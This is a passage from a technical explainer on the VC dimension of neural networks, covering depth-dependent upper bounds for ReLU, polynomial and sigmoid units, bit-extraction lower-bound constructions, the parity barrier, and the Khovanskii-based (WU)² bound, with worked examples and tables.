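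- If only the first unit is on, the output is w₃w₁x.
- If only the second is on, it is w₄w₂x.
- If both are on, it is w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x.
- If neither is on, it is 0, so no inequality is necessary.

Five inequalities are therefore enough to decide the label for any weights and any input.

In a general network, number the units so that each receives values only from the inputs and earlier units. One inequality decides whether the first unit is on. The second unit needs two inequalities, one for each state of the first. Unit i needs at most 2^(i−1), one for each combination of states of the earlier units, and the output unit is no exception. All U units together need at most 2^U − 1 inequalities. For ReLU units, their degree in the weights and inputs is at most U + 1. The theorem gives a VC dimension of at most

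2W log₂(8e(U + 1) · 2^U),

which is about 2WU, because the logarithm of 2^U is U.

For the worked network this comes to about 13.4 million, some 15 times the layer-by-layer bound. It is more useful for very narrow and deep networks. A network with 10 inputs and 999 hidden layers of two ReLU units each has 6,013 weights and 1,999 units. The bound from the number of units is about 24 million, while the layer-by-layer bound is about 84 million. When every layer has only a few units, U is proportional to L, so WU is of order WL, with no logarithmic factor. Bartlett and colleagues use a version of their lower-bound construction to show that the order WU is the best possible for ReLU networks. Since U is at most W, the bound also implies Goldberg and Jerrum's order W².

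### Why degree two adds another factor of depth

With squared ReLU units, the degree of the polynomials grows much faster. A first-layer total has degree 1 in the weights. Squaring doubles this to 2, and multiplying by a second-layer weight makes it 3. Each later layer doubles the degree again and adds 1.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree with ReLU units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
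| Degree with squared ReLU units | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1,023 |

For an activation of degree d, the totals in layer i have degree 1 + d + d² + … + d^(i−1). The degree appears only inside a logarithm in the bound, but the logarithm of d^(i−1) is (i − 1) log d, which itself grows with the layer number. Multiplying by the exponent Wᵢ and adding up the layers gives a bound of order

L̄W log(pU) + L̄LW log d.

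The first term is the same as for piecewise linear units. The second term is new and is of order WL² when the weights are spread evenly over the layers. It vanishes when d = 1 because log d = 0.

The difference is small in shallow networks. Bartlett and colleagues use a slightly larger and simpler expression for the degree, 1 + (i − 1)d^(i−1). With squared ReLU units in the worked network, their formula gives about 962,000, only 8% more than with ordinary ReLU units. For the network with 99 hidden layers of 14 units, it gives about 126 million, five times the 25 million for ordinary ReLU units.

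The factor L² arises only if the activation has both several pieces and a degree of at least two. If it has a single piece, as with x², there are no regions to cut, so the output for each input is one polynomial in the weights, and applying the sign-pattern lemma once is enough. The polynomial's degree is exponential in L, so the bound is of order WL log d. For the worked network with x² as its activation, the output has degree 15 in the weights, and the bound is about 214,000, or 10 points per weight. This is less than a quarter of the bound for ReLU units. Sakurai (1998) states in *Tight Bounds for the VC-Dimension of Piecewise Polynomial Networks* that WL log d is the correct order for single-piece activations.

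Activations with straight pieces produce one factor of L because every layer cuts the regions again. An activation with a single curved piece also produces one, because the degree grows exponentially with depth. For activations with several curved pieces, the proof multiplies the two factors to get L². This count allows for every layer cutting each region as many times as the high degree of its polynomials permits, but no known network comes close to doing this in all layers at once.

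### The open gap

For piecewise polynomial activations of degree two or more, the best upper bounds are of order WL² + WL log W and of order WU. The best lower bound is of order WL log(W/L), the same as for ReLU units. If W is much larger than L, the first upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about L/log W, so the gap matters only when the number of layers exceeds the logarithm of the number of weights, which is about 20 for a million weights. The bound WU narrows the gap for networks with fewer than about L units per layer, since U is then smaller than L².

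Bit extraction, the method behind the lower bound, stores many labels in the binary digits of one weight. Bartlett and colleagues argue that closing the gap will require a different technique. They prove that a piecewise linear network with L layers can extract at most order L log(W/L) digits, but the general version of their theorem allows on the order of L² log d more when the activation has degree d ≥ 2. The theorem therefore rules out a better lower bound by bit extraction for piecewise linear units, but not for units of degree 2 or higher.

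Recent papers still rely on the older bounds. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses WL log W + WL² for piecewise polynomial activations. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses both W² and L²W log W for powers of the ReLU function, and the second is weaker than the 1998 bound when L is large. For ordinary ReLU units, *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) uses WL log W. When L is fixed, as in many applications, all the bounds that include L are of order W log W, so there is little reason to look for a sharper one.

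Other recent work extends the bounds to the derivatives of networks. This matters for physics-informed neural networks, which people train to satisfy a differential equation. Their training error depends on the network's derivatives with respect to its inputs, so a guarantee about the number of examples has to account for the VC dimension of these derivatives. Ordinary ReLU units are unsuitable for second-order equations because their second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so researchers often use higher powers of ReLU.

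The layer-by-layer count changes little when the network is differentiated. On a region where every unit stays on one piece, the output is a polynomial in the weights and the inputs. Its derivative with respect to an input is also a polynomial, with no higher degree in the weights. In a paper on the accuracy of physics-informed networks, Tepakbong, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that first and second derivatives of squared ReLU networks have a VC dimension of at most order WL(L + log k), where k is the largest number of units in a layer. This bound covers a larger class of functions, but it has the same L² term as the bound for the networks themselves, so it doesn't narrow the gap.

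Zhou and Shi (2025), in *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds*, state a bound that grows only linearly with depth. It covers derivatives up to order s of networks whose activation is a fixed power of ReLU, of degree two or more. They show that a network with 3^s times as many weights and two more layers can compute each derivative, then apply the layer-by-layer count to this larger network to get a bound of order s · 3^s · WL log W.

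This bound would remove the L² term for these derivatives if it held for every depth, but their proof supports it only when L is at most of order log W. The polynomials in the proof have a degree that grows exponentially with L, and the logarithm of that degree again contributes a term of order WL². For deeper networks, this term outgrows WL log W. Their approximation theorem is unaffected because its networks have a fixed number of layers.

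Deep networks that use high powers of ReLU are also hard to train. Zhou and Shi fitted such networks to a smooth function on a sphere and found that adding layers tended to make training unstable for powers above three. A five-layer network with the fifth power converged only after they rescaled the activations, normalized each layer, capped activations and weights, and lowered the learning rate. It took much longer to train and was not clearly more accurate than a two-layer network.

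## Bit extraction: how deep networks shatter more points than they have weights

Bit extraction stores many labels as the binary digits of one weight. The first layers select one stored number, and the later layers extract the digit that gives the input's label. A network that stores t numbers and can extract s digits from each shatters st points. Each stored number takes about one weight, while each further digit takes a few more weights and usually more layers. All the known lower bounds that grow with depth use this technique.

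The sine class with infinite VC dimension also stores its labels as digits, and a single evaluation of the sine can extract any digit, however many there are. A network of simple units must extract the digits layer by layer, so its VC dimension stays finite.

### Koiran and Sontag's network

Goldberg and Jerrum proved an upper bound of order W², but it was not known whether any network reached it. The true order could still have been W log W, as for threshold networks, and Maass included the question in a list of open problems. In 1995, Koiran and Sontag showed that networks combining threshold units with linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged, can reach order W². They called the result somewhat surprising, because the VC dimension is at most proportional to W in purely linear networks and to W log W in pure threshold networks.

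Their network shatters the grid of points (a, b), where a and b are integers from 1 to q. For each b, the labels of (1, b), …, (q, b) are the binary digits of a number w_b between 0 and 1. Let H be the threshold function. The network has three parts.

1. The first part selects the number w_b. It computes w₁ + (w₂ − w₁)·H(b − 1.5) + (w₃ − w₂)·H(b − 2.5) and so on up to w_q. For a given b, the first b − 1 threshold units are on, and the sum collapses to w_b.
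2. The second part unpacks the digits of w_b. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least 1/2. Doubling the number and subtracting this digit moves the next digit into first place, and the same step then yields that digit. Each round takes one threshold unit and one linear unit.
3. The third part picks digit a. It uses the same kind of sum as the first part, with the digits in place of the stored numbers and a in place of b. The digits are now outputs of other units instead of weights, and a unit can't multiply two outputs. But if u and v are both 0 or 1, their product equals H(u + v − 1.5), so another threshold unit can do it.

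| Part | Threshold units | Linear units | Weights | q = 3 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select a number | q − 1 | 1 | 3q − 2 | 7 | 298 |
| Unpack its digits | q | q | 4q | 12 | 400 |
| Pick one digit | 4q − 4 | 1 | 12q − 11 | 25 | 1,189 |
| Total | 6q − 5 | q + 2 | 19q − 13 | 44 | 1,887 |

(The count leaves out the biases of linear units where they are zero.)

For q = 3, there are nine points and 2⁹ = 512 labellings. Each of the three stored numbers can take eight values, which gives 8³ = 512 combinations, one for each labelling.

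| b | Label of (1, b) | Label of (2, b) | Label of (3, b) | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.101 = 5/8 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.011 = 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.110 = 6/8 |

For example, the point (3, 2) should have label 1. The first part computes 5/8 − (2/8)·H(b − 1.5) + (3/8)·H(b − 2.5). For b = 2, only the first threshold unit is on, so the result is 3/8.

The second part starts from 3/8. This is less than 1/2, so the first digit is 0, and doubling gives 6/8. That is at least 1/2, so the second digit is 1. Doubling and subtracting 1 leaves 1/2, so the third digit is also 1.

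The third part computes 0 + (1 − 0)·H(a − 1.5) + (1 − 1)·H(a − 2.5), which is 1 for a = 3. Replacing the stored number 3/8 with 2/8 changes the label of this point to 0.

With q = 3, the network has far more weights than points. But the number of points grows as q² and the number of weights only as 19q, so points first outnumber weights at q = 19, with 361 points and 348 weights. At q = 100, the network shatters 10,000 points with 1,887 weights.

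Only q of these weights change from one labelling to another, and each has q binary digits. Goldberg and Jerrum observe that a class with k parameters of d binary digits each contains at most 2^(kd) classifiers and so shatters at most kd points. The limit here is therefore q² points, and the network reaches it, but it needs weights whose precision grows with q.

### Other inputs and other activations

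Koiran and Sontag also shatter the integers from 0 to q² − 1 with a network that has a single input, so the grid is not essential. A search stage in front of the network tests, for each multiple of q, whether the input lies in the block of q integers starting there. This splits the input into a quotient and a remainder, which serve as the two grid coordinates.

A Boolean version works when q is a power of two. Half of the input bits encode a in binary and the other half encode b, and two linear units convert them to numbers. The table gives all three versions for q = 1,024, where each shatters 1,048,576 points.

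| Input coordinates | Values of each coordinate | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,575 | about 27,600 |
| 2 | 1 to 1,024 | 19,443 |
| 20 | 0 or 1 | 19,465 |

The last version can compute every Boolean function of 20 variables. In general, this construction can do so for k variables with on the order of 2^(k/2) weights, while pure threshold networks need about 2^k/k. Input resolution matters here only because the network needs at least q² distinct inputs, which can come from one very fine coordinate or 20 coarse ones.

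Koiran and Sontag then replace both kinds of unit by a single activation g. It has to approach two different limits at plus and minus infinity, and at some point x₀ it must have a derivative other than zero. The standard sigmoid qualifies. With a small number ε, the two replacements are:

- g(x/ε) in place of a threshold unit. From far enough away, any such function looks like a step.
- [g(x₀ + εx) − g(x₀)]/(ε·g′(x₀)) in place of a linear unit. From close enough up, a smooth curve looks straight.

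For the sigmoid with x₀ = 0 and ε = 0.01, a total of 0.1 gives 0.99995 instead of 1 in the first case, and a total of 1 gives 0.99999 instead of 1 in the second. The scaling factors can go into the weights and biases of neighbouring units, so the number of weights at most doubles. The replacement only has to work on a finite set of points, so one can shift the thresholds to make every total nonzero on these points. A small enough ε then leaves every label unchanged. Sigmoid networks can therefore also have a VC dimension of order W².

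ReLU has no finite limit at plus infinity, but a more general theorem covers it. Koiran and Sontag state that every activation made up of finitely many twice differentiable pieces gives a VC dimension of order W², with three possible exceptions:

- Piecewise constant activations give at most order W log W.
- Activations of the form cx + d give at most W.
- Activations that follow one sloping straight line except at a few isolated points give at most order W², but the largest known examples reach only W log W.

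The conference paper had no room for the proof.

### Limiting the depth

The second part of Koiran and Sontag's network takes two layers per digit, so the whole network has about 2q layers. Its VC dimension reaches order W² only because its depth grows in proportion to its number of weights. In their 1998 paper, Bartlett and colleagues asked how large the VC dimension can be when the number of layers is limited. They let the count of stored numbers, t, differ from the number of digits in each, s.

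Their inputs are pairs of 0/1 vectors. The first vector has t coordinates and a single 1, which marks a stored number. The second has s coordinates and a single 1, which marks a digit of that number. The t stored numbers are the weights of one linear unit, so the unit outputs the marked number. The doubling step then extracts its digits one by one, and the last layers output the marked digit. The network has 2s layers and 10s + t − 7 parameters, and it shatters st points.

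With 10,000 parameters and 20 layers, s is 10 and t is 9,907, so the network shatters 99,070 points. With the same number of parameters and 40 layers, s doubles to 20 while t drops only to 9,807, so the network shatters 196,140 points. In general, W parameters and L layers are enough to shatter about WL/4 points, as long as W is at least 10L − 14. This gives a lower bound of order WL, which also holds for sigmoid units by the same replacement as before.

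Bartlett and colleagues say that their 1998 proof follows one by Goldberg and Jerrum for programs that compute with real numbers. Their contribution was to carry out the steps in a network and count its layers and parameters. Later papers, including *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024), nevertheless credit the 1998 paper with introducing bit extraction.

### ReLU units and several digits at a time

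The 2019 paper by Bartlett and colleagues gives a version that uses only ReLU units. A network that extracts one digit at a time has 2 + t + 32s parameters and 3 + 5s layers, and it shatters the same st pairs of vectors. With s = 100 and t = 3,200, it has 6,402 parameters in 503 layers and shatters 320,000 points, or about 50 per parameter. About half of the parameters belong to the first unit, which selects the stored number.

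This example is large enough to prove that depth matters. The upper bound for threshold networks implies that one with 6,402 parameters can shatter at most about 168,000 points, whatever its depth. A two-layer ReLU network with the same number of parameters can shatter at most about 234,000, by the layer-by-layer bound.

The inputs are again vectors of zeros and ones, so they fit into a grid with D = 1. Coarse inputs therefore do not remove the effect of depth. The upper bounds hold for real inputs of any resolution, so finer inputs can't raise the order of growth and can only make up for a lack of coordinates. The network in the example has 3,300 input coordinates, exactly two of which are 1 in each input.

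ReLU units make extracting a digit harder in one respect. The first digit of a number jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, but the output of a ReLU network is a continuous function. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) points out that such a network can't extract digits correctly on the whole interval from 0 to 1. It only needs to be right for numbers with s digits, however. These are 2^(−s) apart, so the output can climb from 0 to 1 on a steep ramp between two of them. With σ(x) = max(0, x), the function

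σ(1 − σ((a − x)/ε)) + σ(1 − σ((x − b)/ε)) − 1

is 1 if x lies between a and b, and 0 if x lies at least ε outside that range. Bartlett and colleagues choose ε as a quarter of the distance between neighbouring numbers.

These functions can also extract r digits at once, with one function for each of 2^r equal parts of the interval from 0 to 1. The part that contains the number determines its first r digits. For r = 2, the binary number 0.1011, or 11/16, lies in the third quarter, so its first two digits are 1 and 0. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 2 leaves 3/4, or 0.11, which goes to the next block.

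A block that extracts r digits always has five layers, but its parameter count is (11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2, which is 28 for one digit, 250 for four and 4,882 for eight. Larger blocks extract more digits with the same number of layers but leave fewer parameters to store numbers. The next table shows this trade-off for a network with a million parameters and 100 blocks (503 layers).

| Digits per block r | Digits per number s | Stored numbers t | Points shattered |
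|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 996,798 | 99.7 million |
| 2 | 200 | 993,398 | 198.7 million |
| 4 | 400 | 973,398 | 389.4 million |
| 6 | 600 | 887,398 | 532.4 million |
| 7 | 700 | 765,198 | 535.6 million |
| 8 | 800 | 508,598 | 406.9 million |

The best block size grows with the logarithm of W/L, the average number of parameters per layer. Bartlett and colleagues set r to ½·log₂(W/L). When W/L is large, the blocks use only a small share of the parameters, so t is close to W, while s is about L·log₂(W/L)/16. The network therefore shatters about WL·log₂(W/L)/16 points, which improves the 1998 lower bound by a factor of order log(W/L).

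Other papers have adapted the technique to approximate functions. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces* gives the network the digit's position as an integer instead of a 0/1 vector. The network has width 2^(r+1) + 3 and depth 4⌈s/r⌉ + 1. For s = 100 digits, r = 1 gives a width of 7 and a depth of 401, while r = 5 gives a width of 67 and a depth of 81.

*Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) extracts digits from the inputs instead of the weights. A network only two units wider than the number of input coordinates packs the leading digits of all coordinates into a single number. It succeeds with probability above 1 − δ on uniformly random inputs, but its weights may have to grow in proportion to 1/δ. Some inputs fall on the ramps, so the error can't be zero.

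*Three Quantization Regimes* stores the labels as the digits of a ternary number, using only 0 and 1. Such a number is less than 1/6 if its first digit is 0 and at least 1/3 if its first digit is 1, so a ramp with slope 6 can read the first digit however many digits follow. In binary, 0.0111 and 0.1000 are neighbours, and the necessary slope doubles with every further digit.

### The parity barrier

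A piecewise linear network with L layers can extract at most order L log(W/L) binary digits from a number. Bartlett and colleagues prove this by considering only the last digit. If a number has s binary digits after the point, multiplying it by 2^s gives an integer that is odd exactly when the last digit is 1. A network that can extract the last digit can therefore compute the parity of every integer from 0 to 2^s − 1.

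Suppose that a ReLU network does this with an error of less than 1/2.

1. As the input runs from 0 to 2^s − 1, the parity changes 2^s − 1 times. Each time, the output has to cross the value 1/2.
2. The output is a piecewise linear function of the input, and each straight piece crosses 1/2 at most once. (A piece that is constantly 1/2 would not give the right parity anywhere.) So the output has at least 2^s − 1 pieces.
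3. Each layer can multiply the number of pieces by at most a constant times the number of its incoming connections. The product over all layers is largest when the connections are spread evenly, and it is then at most (24W/L)^L.
4. Hence 2^s − 1 ≤ (24W/L)^L, which gives s ≤ L·log₂(26W/L).

For 100-digit numbers, this means a five-layer network needs at least 200,000 parameters, while a ten-layer network needs at least about 400. A 2016 construction by Matus Telgarsky computes the parity of s-digit numbers exactly, and its number of layers and number of parameters are both proportional to s.

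A bit-extraction network stores at most W numbers, so it shatters at most WL·log₂(26W/L) points, which is the same order as the lower bound. For a million parameters and 503 layers, the limit on s is about 7,900 digits, compared with 700 in the best row of the table. A more efficient design might therefore gain a factor of about ten, but it could not raise the order of growth.

The barrier applies only to bit extraction, and a network could in principle shatter more points by producing its labels in some other way. For most piecewise linear networks, however, another method could not raise the order of the lower bound, because the upper bound already has the same order.

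### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

For ReLU networks, the lower bound WL log(W/L) and the upper bound WL log W agree up to a constant factor as long as L is less than W^0.99, a condition Bartlett and colleagues expect all networks to meet in practice. The constant can be large, because log(W/L) is only a hundredth of log W when L = W^0.99. For a million weights and 1,000 layers, log(W/L) is half of log W.

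If L is proportional to W, the largest VC dimension is of order W². Between these two ranges, the correct logarithmic factor is unknown.

The constants are less certain than the order of growth. A network with a million parameters and 503 layers can shatter at most about 18 billion points, however its units are connected. The best construction in the table shatters 536 million, about a thirty-fourth of that bound.

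The 2019 construction doesn't give a lower bound for very shallow networks, because even a single block makes eight layers. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* nevertheless cites it for two-layer ReLU networks. The lower bound of order W log W still holds for two layers with real inputs, because Sakurai proved it for threshold networks and two ReLU units can imitate a threshold unit on any finite set of points.

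The one-digit construction also reaches the upper bound of order WU. It has 13s + 2 units. If s stays fixed and t grows, almost all parameters store numbers, so the number of shattered points approaches WU/13. A network can therefore reach order WU at any depth beyond eight layers, provided that most of its weights lead into the first unit.

In networks of fixed width, the number of weights is proportional to the number of layers L, so all these bounds grow as L². *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves the lower bound for a single real input by showing that networks of width 11 and depth 15k + 2 can shatter a number of points proportional to k². According to *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), the VC dimension of fully connected networks can grow as the square of their number of parameters only if their width stays fixed as their depth grows.

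Kong and colleagues point out that most of these constructions rely on special wiring that leaves out many connections. Their own lower bounds, for threshold networks with added linear units, hold when all hidden layers have the same width. With even one linear unit per layer, such a network shatters more points than it has weights once it is much deeper than it is wide. For ReLU networks with L layers of width p, they use earlier results to show that the VC dimension is of order L²p², up to logarithmic factors. This is again L times the number of weights, so the effect of depth does not depend on special wiring.

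### Sakurai's bounds from 1998

The proceedings that contain the 1998 paper by Bartlett and colleagues also contain one by Sakurai, whose abstract already states a lower bound with both a depth factor and a logarithm. In the symbols used here, it is of order

WL log(dkU/L),

where d is the degree of the activation and k is its number of pieces. For ReLU units, d is 1 and k is 2, so the bound is WL log(2U/L). The 2019 bound is WL log(W/L).

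The two bounds differ in the logarithm, where Sakurai's has the number of units instead of the number of weights. Since 2U is at most W, Sakurai's logarithm is never the larger one. In a fully connected network with layers of width p, U/L is about p and W/L is about p², so Sakurai's logarithm is about half the other. If each unit has only a few connections, U is proportional to W and the two bounds have the same order, so Sakurai's formula is as strong as the later theorem for the best wiring with given W and L.

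The proofs differ more than the formulas do. Sakurai gives a detailed proof only for activations that are a single polynomial, such as x². He stores the labels in a sequence of values instead of in binary digits. The sequence comes from repeatedly applying the function f(x) = (16/3)·x(1 − x) to a starting number y. For every list of labels, some y makes the i-th result at least 3/4 if the i-th label is 1, and at most 1/4 if it is 0.

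A second starting value marks the position of the label. For the second position, this value is about 0.0493 and produces the sequence 1/4, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The network multiplies the two sequences term by term and adds the products. The sum is at least 3/4 if the marked label is 1 and less than 7/12 if it is 0, so a threshold of 2/3 separates the cases. The network computes each product from squares, using the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

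For activations with several pieces, Sakurai only outlines the proof, "for the scarcity of space". He replaces each polynomial unit with an array of units that together produce many more pieces, and keeps the rest of the polynomial construction, including its multiplications. ReLU units can't square a number exactly, and he doesn't explain how they would do the multiplications. The 2019 proof avoids this problem because it only multiplies zeros and ones, and max(0, x + y − 1) gives their product.

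Sakurai also anticipated later upper bounds. For piecewise linear activations with a fixed number of pieces, his first bound is of order WL log U, without the L² term in the bound that Bartlett and colleagues published at the same time. His second is of order WU. In their 1998 paper, Bartlett and colleagues credit Sakurai with similar upper bounds and better lower bounds. The 2019 paper does not cite his work and gives WL and W log W as the best earlier lower bounds. It was the first of these papers to give a complete proof of the lower bound for ReLU networks.

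## Sigmoid networks with real-valued inputs

With real-valued inputs, a network of U standard sigmoid units, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and W weights has a VC dimension of at most order (WU)². Karpinski and Macintyre first presented this bound in 1995 and gave the full proof in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks* (1997). A network has no more units than weights, so the bound is at most of order W⁴. The best lower bound, from Koiran and Sontag's bit extraction, is of order W², and no one has yet closed the gap between the two.

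### Activations that look harmless

The sign-pattern lemma does not apply to sigmoid networks, because their output is not a polynomial in the weights. Take a hidden unit with weight w and no bias, and an output unit with weight v and bias b. On the input 1 the network computes v/(1 + e^(−w)) + b, and on the input √2 it computes v/(1 + e^(−√2·w)) + b. Cutting up the weight space does not help either, since no piece of the sigmoid is a polynomial. (If all inputs are integers, a change of variables does produce polynomials, and two-layer networks then have much smaller bounds.)

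As the sine class shows, a small number of weights does not guarantee a finite VC dimension. Smoothness and a sigmoid-like shape are not enough either. In 1992, Sontag gave the first example of a well-behaved activation for which a tiny network has infinite VC dimension. Anthony and Bartlett give a simpler one:

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) + c·x³·e^(−x²)·sin x.

For small enough c > 0, this function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, curving upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right, just as the sigmoid does. With c = 0.05, the two functions differ by less than 0.02 everywhere. But two hidden units with weights a and −a can cancel the sigmoid part:

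s(ax) + s(−ax) − 1 = 2c·(ax)³·e^(−a²x²)·sin(ax).

For positive a and x, this has the same sign as sin(ax), so the network can shatter arbitrarily many points. For example, a = 5π/8 gives the points 1, 2 and 4 the labels 1, 0 and 1. When c = 0.05, the output at the third point is about 8 × 10^(−26), but the VC dimension depends only on the output's sign.

With the standard sigmoid, the same sum is 0 for every input. A sine term can make the VC dimension infinite because it crosses zero infinitely often, so a proof of a bound for sigmoid networks has to show that sums and compositions of sigmoids cross zero only finitely many times.

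Angus Macintyre and Sontag proved in 1993 that every standard sigmoid network has finite VC dimension. They used model theory, the branch of logic that studies which sets can be defined with given functions. In an o-minimal structure, every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. The sigmoid can be defined in such a structure, but the sine on the whole line cannot, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (2026) extends the finiteness result to feedforward networks built from functions definable in such a structure.

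Finiteness alone does not determine how fast the VC dimension grows. Maass listed as an open problem whether it grows at most polynomially in the number of weights, and Karpinski and Macintyre proved that it does.

### Counting cells with curved boundaries

The proof keeps the geometric part of Warren's argument, which works for any smooth functions, and replaces only the part that requires polynomials.

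1. Fix m inputs. For each input, the weight settings for which the network outputs exactly 0 form a surface in the W-dimensional weight space. The m surfaces divide this space into cells with one labelling each, as the lines did for a single threshold unit. Some labellings may occur only on a surface, but a slight shift of the surfaces opens up a cell for each of these. By Sard's theorem, almost every such shift also removes tangencies and leaves no point where more than W surfaces meet.
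2. The number of cells is at most the total number of connected pieces in all intersections of the surfaces, where the whole space counts as the intersection of none of them. For instance, three lines in general position divide the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 cells, because there is one plane, three lines and three crossing points.
3. Suppose that no intersection has more than B pieces. There are at most (em/W)^W ways to choose up to W of the m surfaces, so Π(m) ≤ B·(em/W)^W.
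4. To find B, consider the weights for which the network outputs 0 on each of up to W chosen inputs. For every hidden unit and every chosen input, introduce two new variables, z for the unit's total and y for its output. One equation sets z equal to the weighted sum, and another states that y·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1. The weights determine all the new variables, so the number of pieces stays the same. The equations now contain only polynomials and simple exponentials e^(−z), of which there are at most q = WU.
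5. A theorem by the mathematician Askold Khovanskii bounds the number of pieces for such equations. The bound is 2^(q(q−1)/2) times factors whose logarithms are only of order q log q. The logarithm of B is therefore about (WU)²/2, which makes the VC dimension at most of order (WU)².

If the outputs were polynomials of degree d in the weights, B would be 2(2d)^W. Step 3 would then give 2(2emd/W)^W, which is the bound in the sign-pattern lemma.

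### Removing one exponential at a time

Khovanskii's method generalizes a simple calculus argument that bounds the number of solutions of e^x = p(x), where p is a quadratic polynomial. At every solution, p(x)·e^(−x) equals 1. Between two neighbouring solutions, the derivative of this product must be zero somewhere, which means that p′(x) = p(x) there. This new equation no longer contains the exponential. It is quadratic and has at most two roots, so the original equation has at most three solutions.

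For systems of equations, Khovanskii's proof also proceeds by induction. As Lotz and Natarajan (2026) explain in *Khovanskii's Bezout-type Theorem for Pfaffian Functions*, each step replaces one exponential by a new variable. It also adds an equation made from derivatives of the others. The degree of this equation is about the sum S of the degrees so far, so each step roughly doubles the sum. After q steps, the added equations have degrees of about

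S, 2S, 4S, …, 2^(q−1)·S.

The system now contains only polynomial equations, so by Bézout's theorem it has at most as many isolated solutions as the product of their degrees. The degrees of the q added equations double from one to the next, and together they contribute S^q · 2^(0+1+…+(q−1)) = S^q · 2^(q(q−1)/2) to this product. The square in the VC bound comes from this exponent, which is quadratic in q.

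The theorem applies to exponentials and, more generally, to any Pfaffian chain, which is a list of functions where the derivatives of each are polynomials in the variables, the function itself and the functions before it. The sigmoid σ forms a chain of length one because its derivative is σ(1 − σ). Sine and cosine don't form a chain in either order, because the derivative of each involves the other. The sine is Pfaffian on a bounded interval but not on the whole line.

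Karpinski and Macintyre's bound holds for all Pfaffian activations. Its main term grows with the square of the length of the activation's Pfaffian chain, and its other terms grow only with the logarithm of the degrees of the chain's polynomials. The arctangent needs a chain of length two and the sigmoid a chain of length one, so the main term is four times as large for the arctangent.

### The bound in numbers

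Anthony and Bartlett work out the constants. A standard sigmoid network with a threshold unit at the output has a VC dimension of at most

(WU)² + 11WU·log₂(18WU²).

For the small network with W = 13 and U = 4, WU is 52. The first term is 2,704 and the second is about 6,790, so the bound is about 9,494. Solving the final inequality numerically instead of simplifying it gives about 4,567, which is about half as large. The next table compares the formula with the corresponding bounds for threshold and ReLU units.

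| Network | W | U | Threshold | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 3 hidden units | 13 | 4 | 89 | 178 | 9,494 |
| 10 inputs, 3 hidden layers of 100 | 21,401 | 301 | 414,000 | 893,000 | 4.15 × 10^13 |

For the larger network, the bound is nearly two billion points per weight, almost all of it from the first term, and no known construction comes close to that.

A staircase function with 1,000 equal steps matches the sigmoid to within 0.001. Because it is piecewise constant, the 1998 formula for piecewise polynomial units applies, and using it in place of the sigmoid lowers the bound for the larger network to about 6.3 million. If the sigmoid network can shatter more points than this, some of its labels must depend on differences of less than 0.001 in the outputs of hidden units. The same bound holds for staircase approximations of Anthony and Bartlett's near-sigmoid function,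 even though the function itself gives infinite VC dimension.

### Between W² and W⁴

The lower bound of order W² requires a network whose depth and number of units both grow in proportion to the number of weights, W. The upper bound for such a network is of order W⁴. With 1,000 weights, W² is a million and W⁴ is a trillion.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is no smaller for networks of fixed depth. If all layers have the same width p, the number of weights W grows as p² and the number of units U as p, so the upper bound of order (WU)² becomes order W³. But the constructions for fixed depth give a lower bound of only order W log W, which carries over from threshold networks to sigmoid networks.

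The upper bound does not contain the number of layers, because the proof counts each unit's exponential the same way regardless of its layer. Unlike the bounds for ReLU networks, the upper and lower bounds for sigmoid networks with real inputs are too far apart to prove that depth affects the VC dimension.

### The obstruction and the attempts to remove it

In their 1995 survey *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, Karpinski and Macintyre split their bound into four terms and called WU(WU − 1) the only "troublesome" one. They traced it to Khovanskii's method, which removes exponentials one at a time. They were working on a way to remove all exponentials at once, and expected it to reduce this term to WU. The remaining terms would then give a bound of order WU log(WU). For a fixed number of units, this is of order W log W, which they regarded as optimal. For a single weight, they could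 already replace the quadratic term with one linear in U, using a method that goes back to G. H. Hardy.

In the 1997 journal version, Karpinski and Macintyre restate this hope in a different form, suspecting that the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) can be lowered to about q^q. This would also give a bound of order WU log(WU), which is at most order W² log W, a logarithmic factor above Koiran and Sontag's lower bound.

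The W⁴ bound has not been improved. D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli (2024) still list it for multilayer networks with sigmoid, tanh or arctangent units in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions*. They attribute the large bounds for Pfaffian activations to the present limits of the mathematics. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* gives (WU)² as the general bound for sigmoid networks, and Tepakbong and colleagues use Karpinski and Macintyre's method for physics-informed networks with tanh units.

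Khovanskii's bound is probably much too large for long chains. Bickerton, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterwise Sharpness of Khovanskii's Bézout-type Bound for Pfaffian Functions*, show that its growth with the degrees is correct if the chain length q is fixed. But the equation e^(e^x) = x² + 5x + 5, which involves a chain of two functions, has three solutions, while the bound allows 64. Bickerton and colleagues report a belief that the true growth with length is exponential in q rather than q². It cannot be slower, because they construct chains with at least 2^q solutions. A better general bound for Pfaffian chains could therefore reduce the VC bound to roughly order WU, but any further reduction would have to use special properties of sigmoid networks. They write that any improvement of Khovanskii's bound would be "a major breakthrough".

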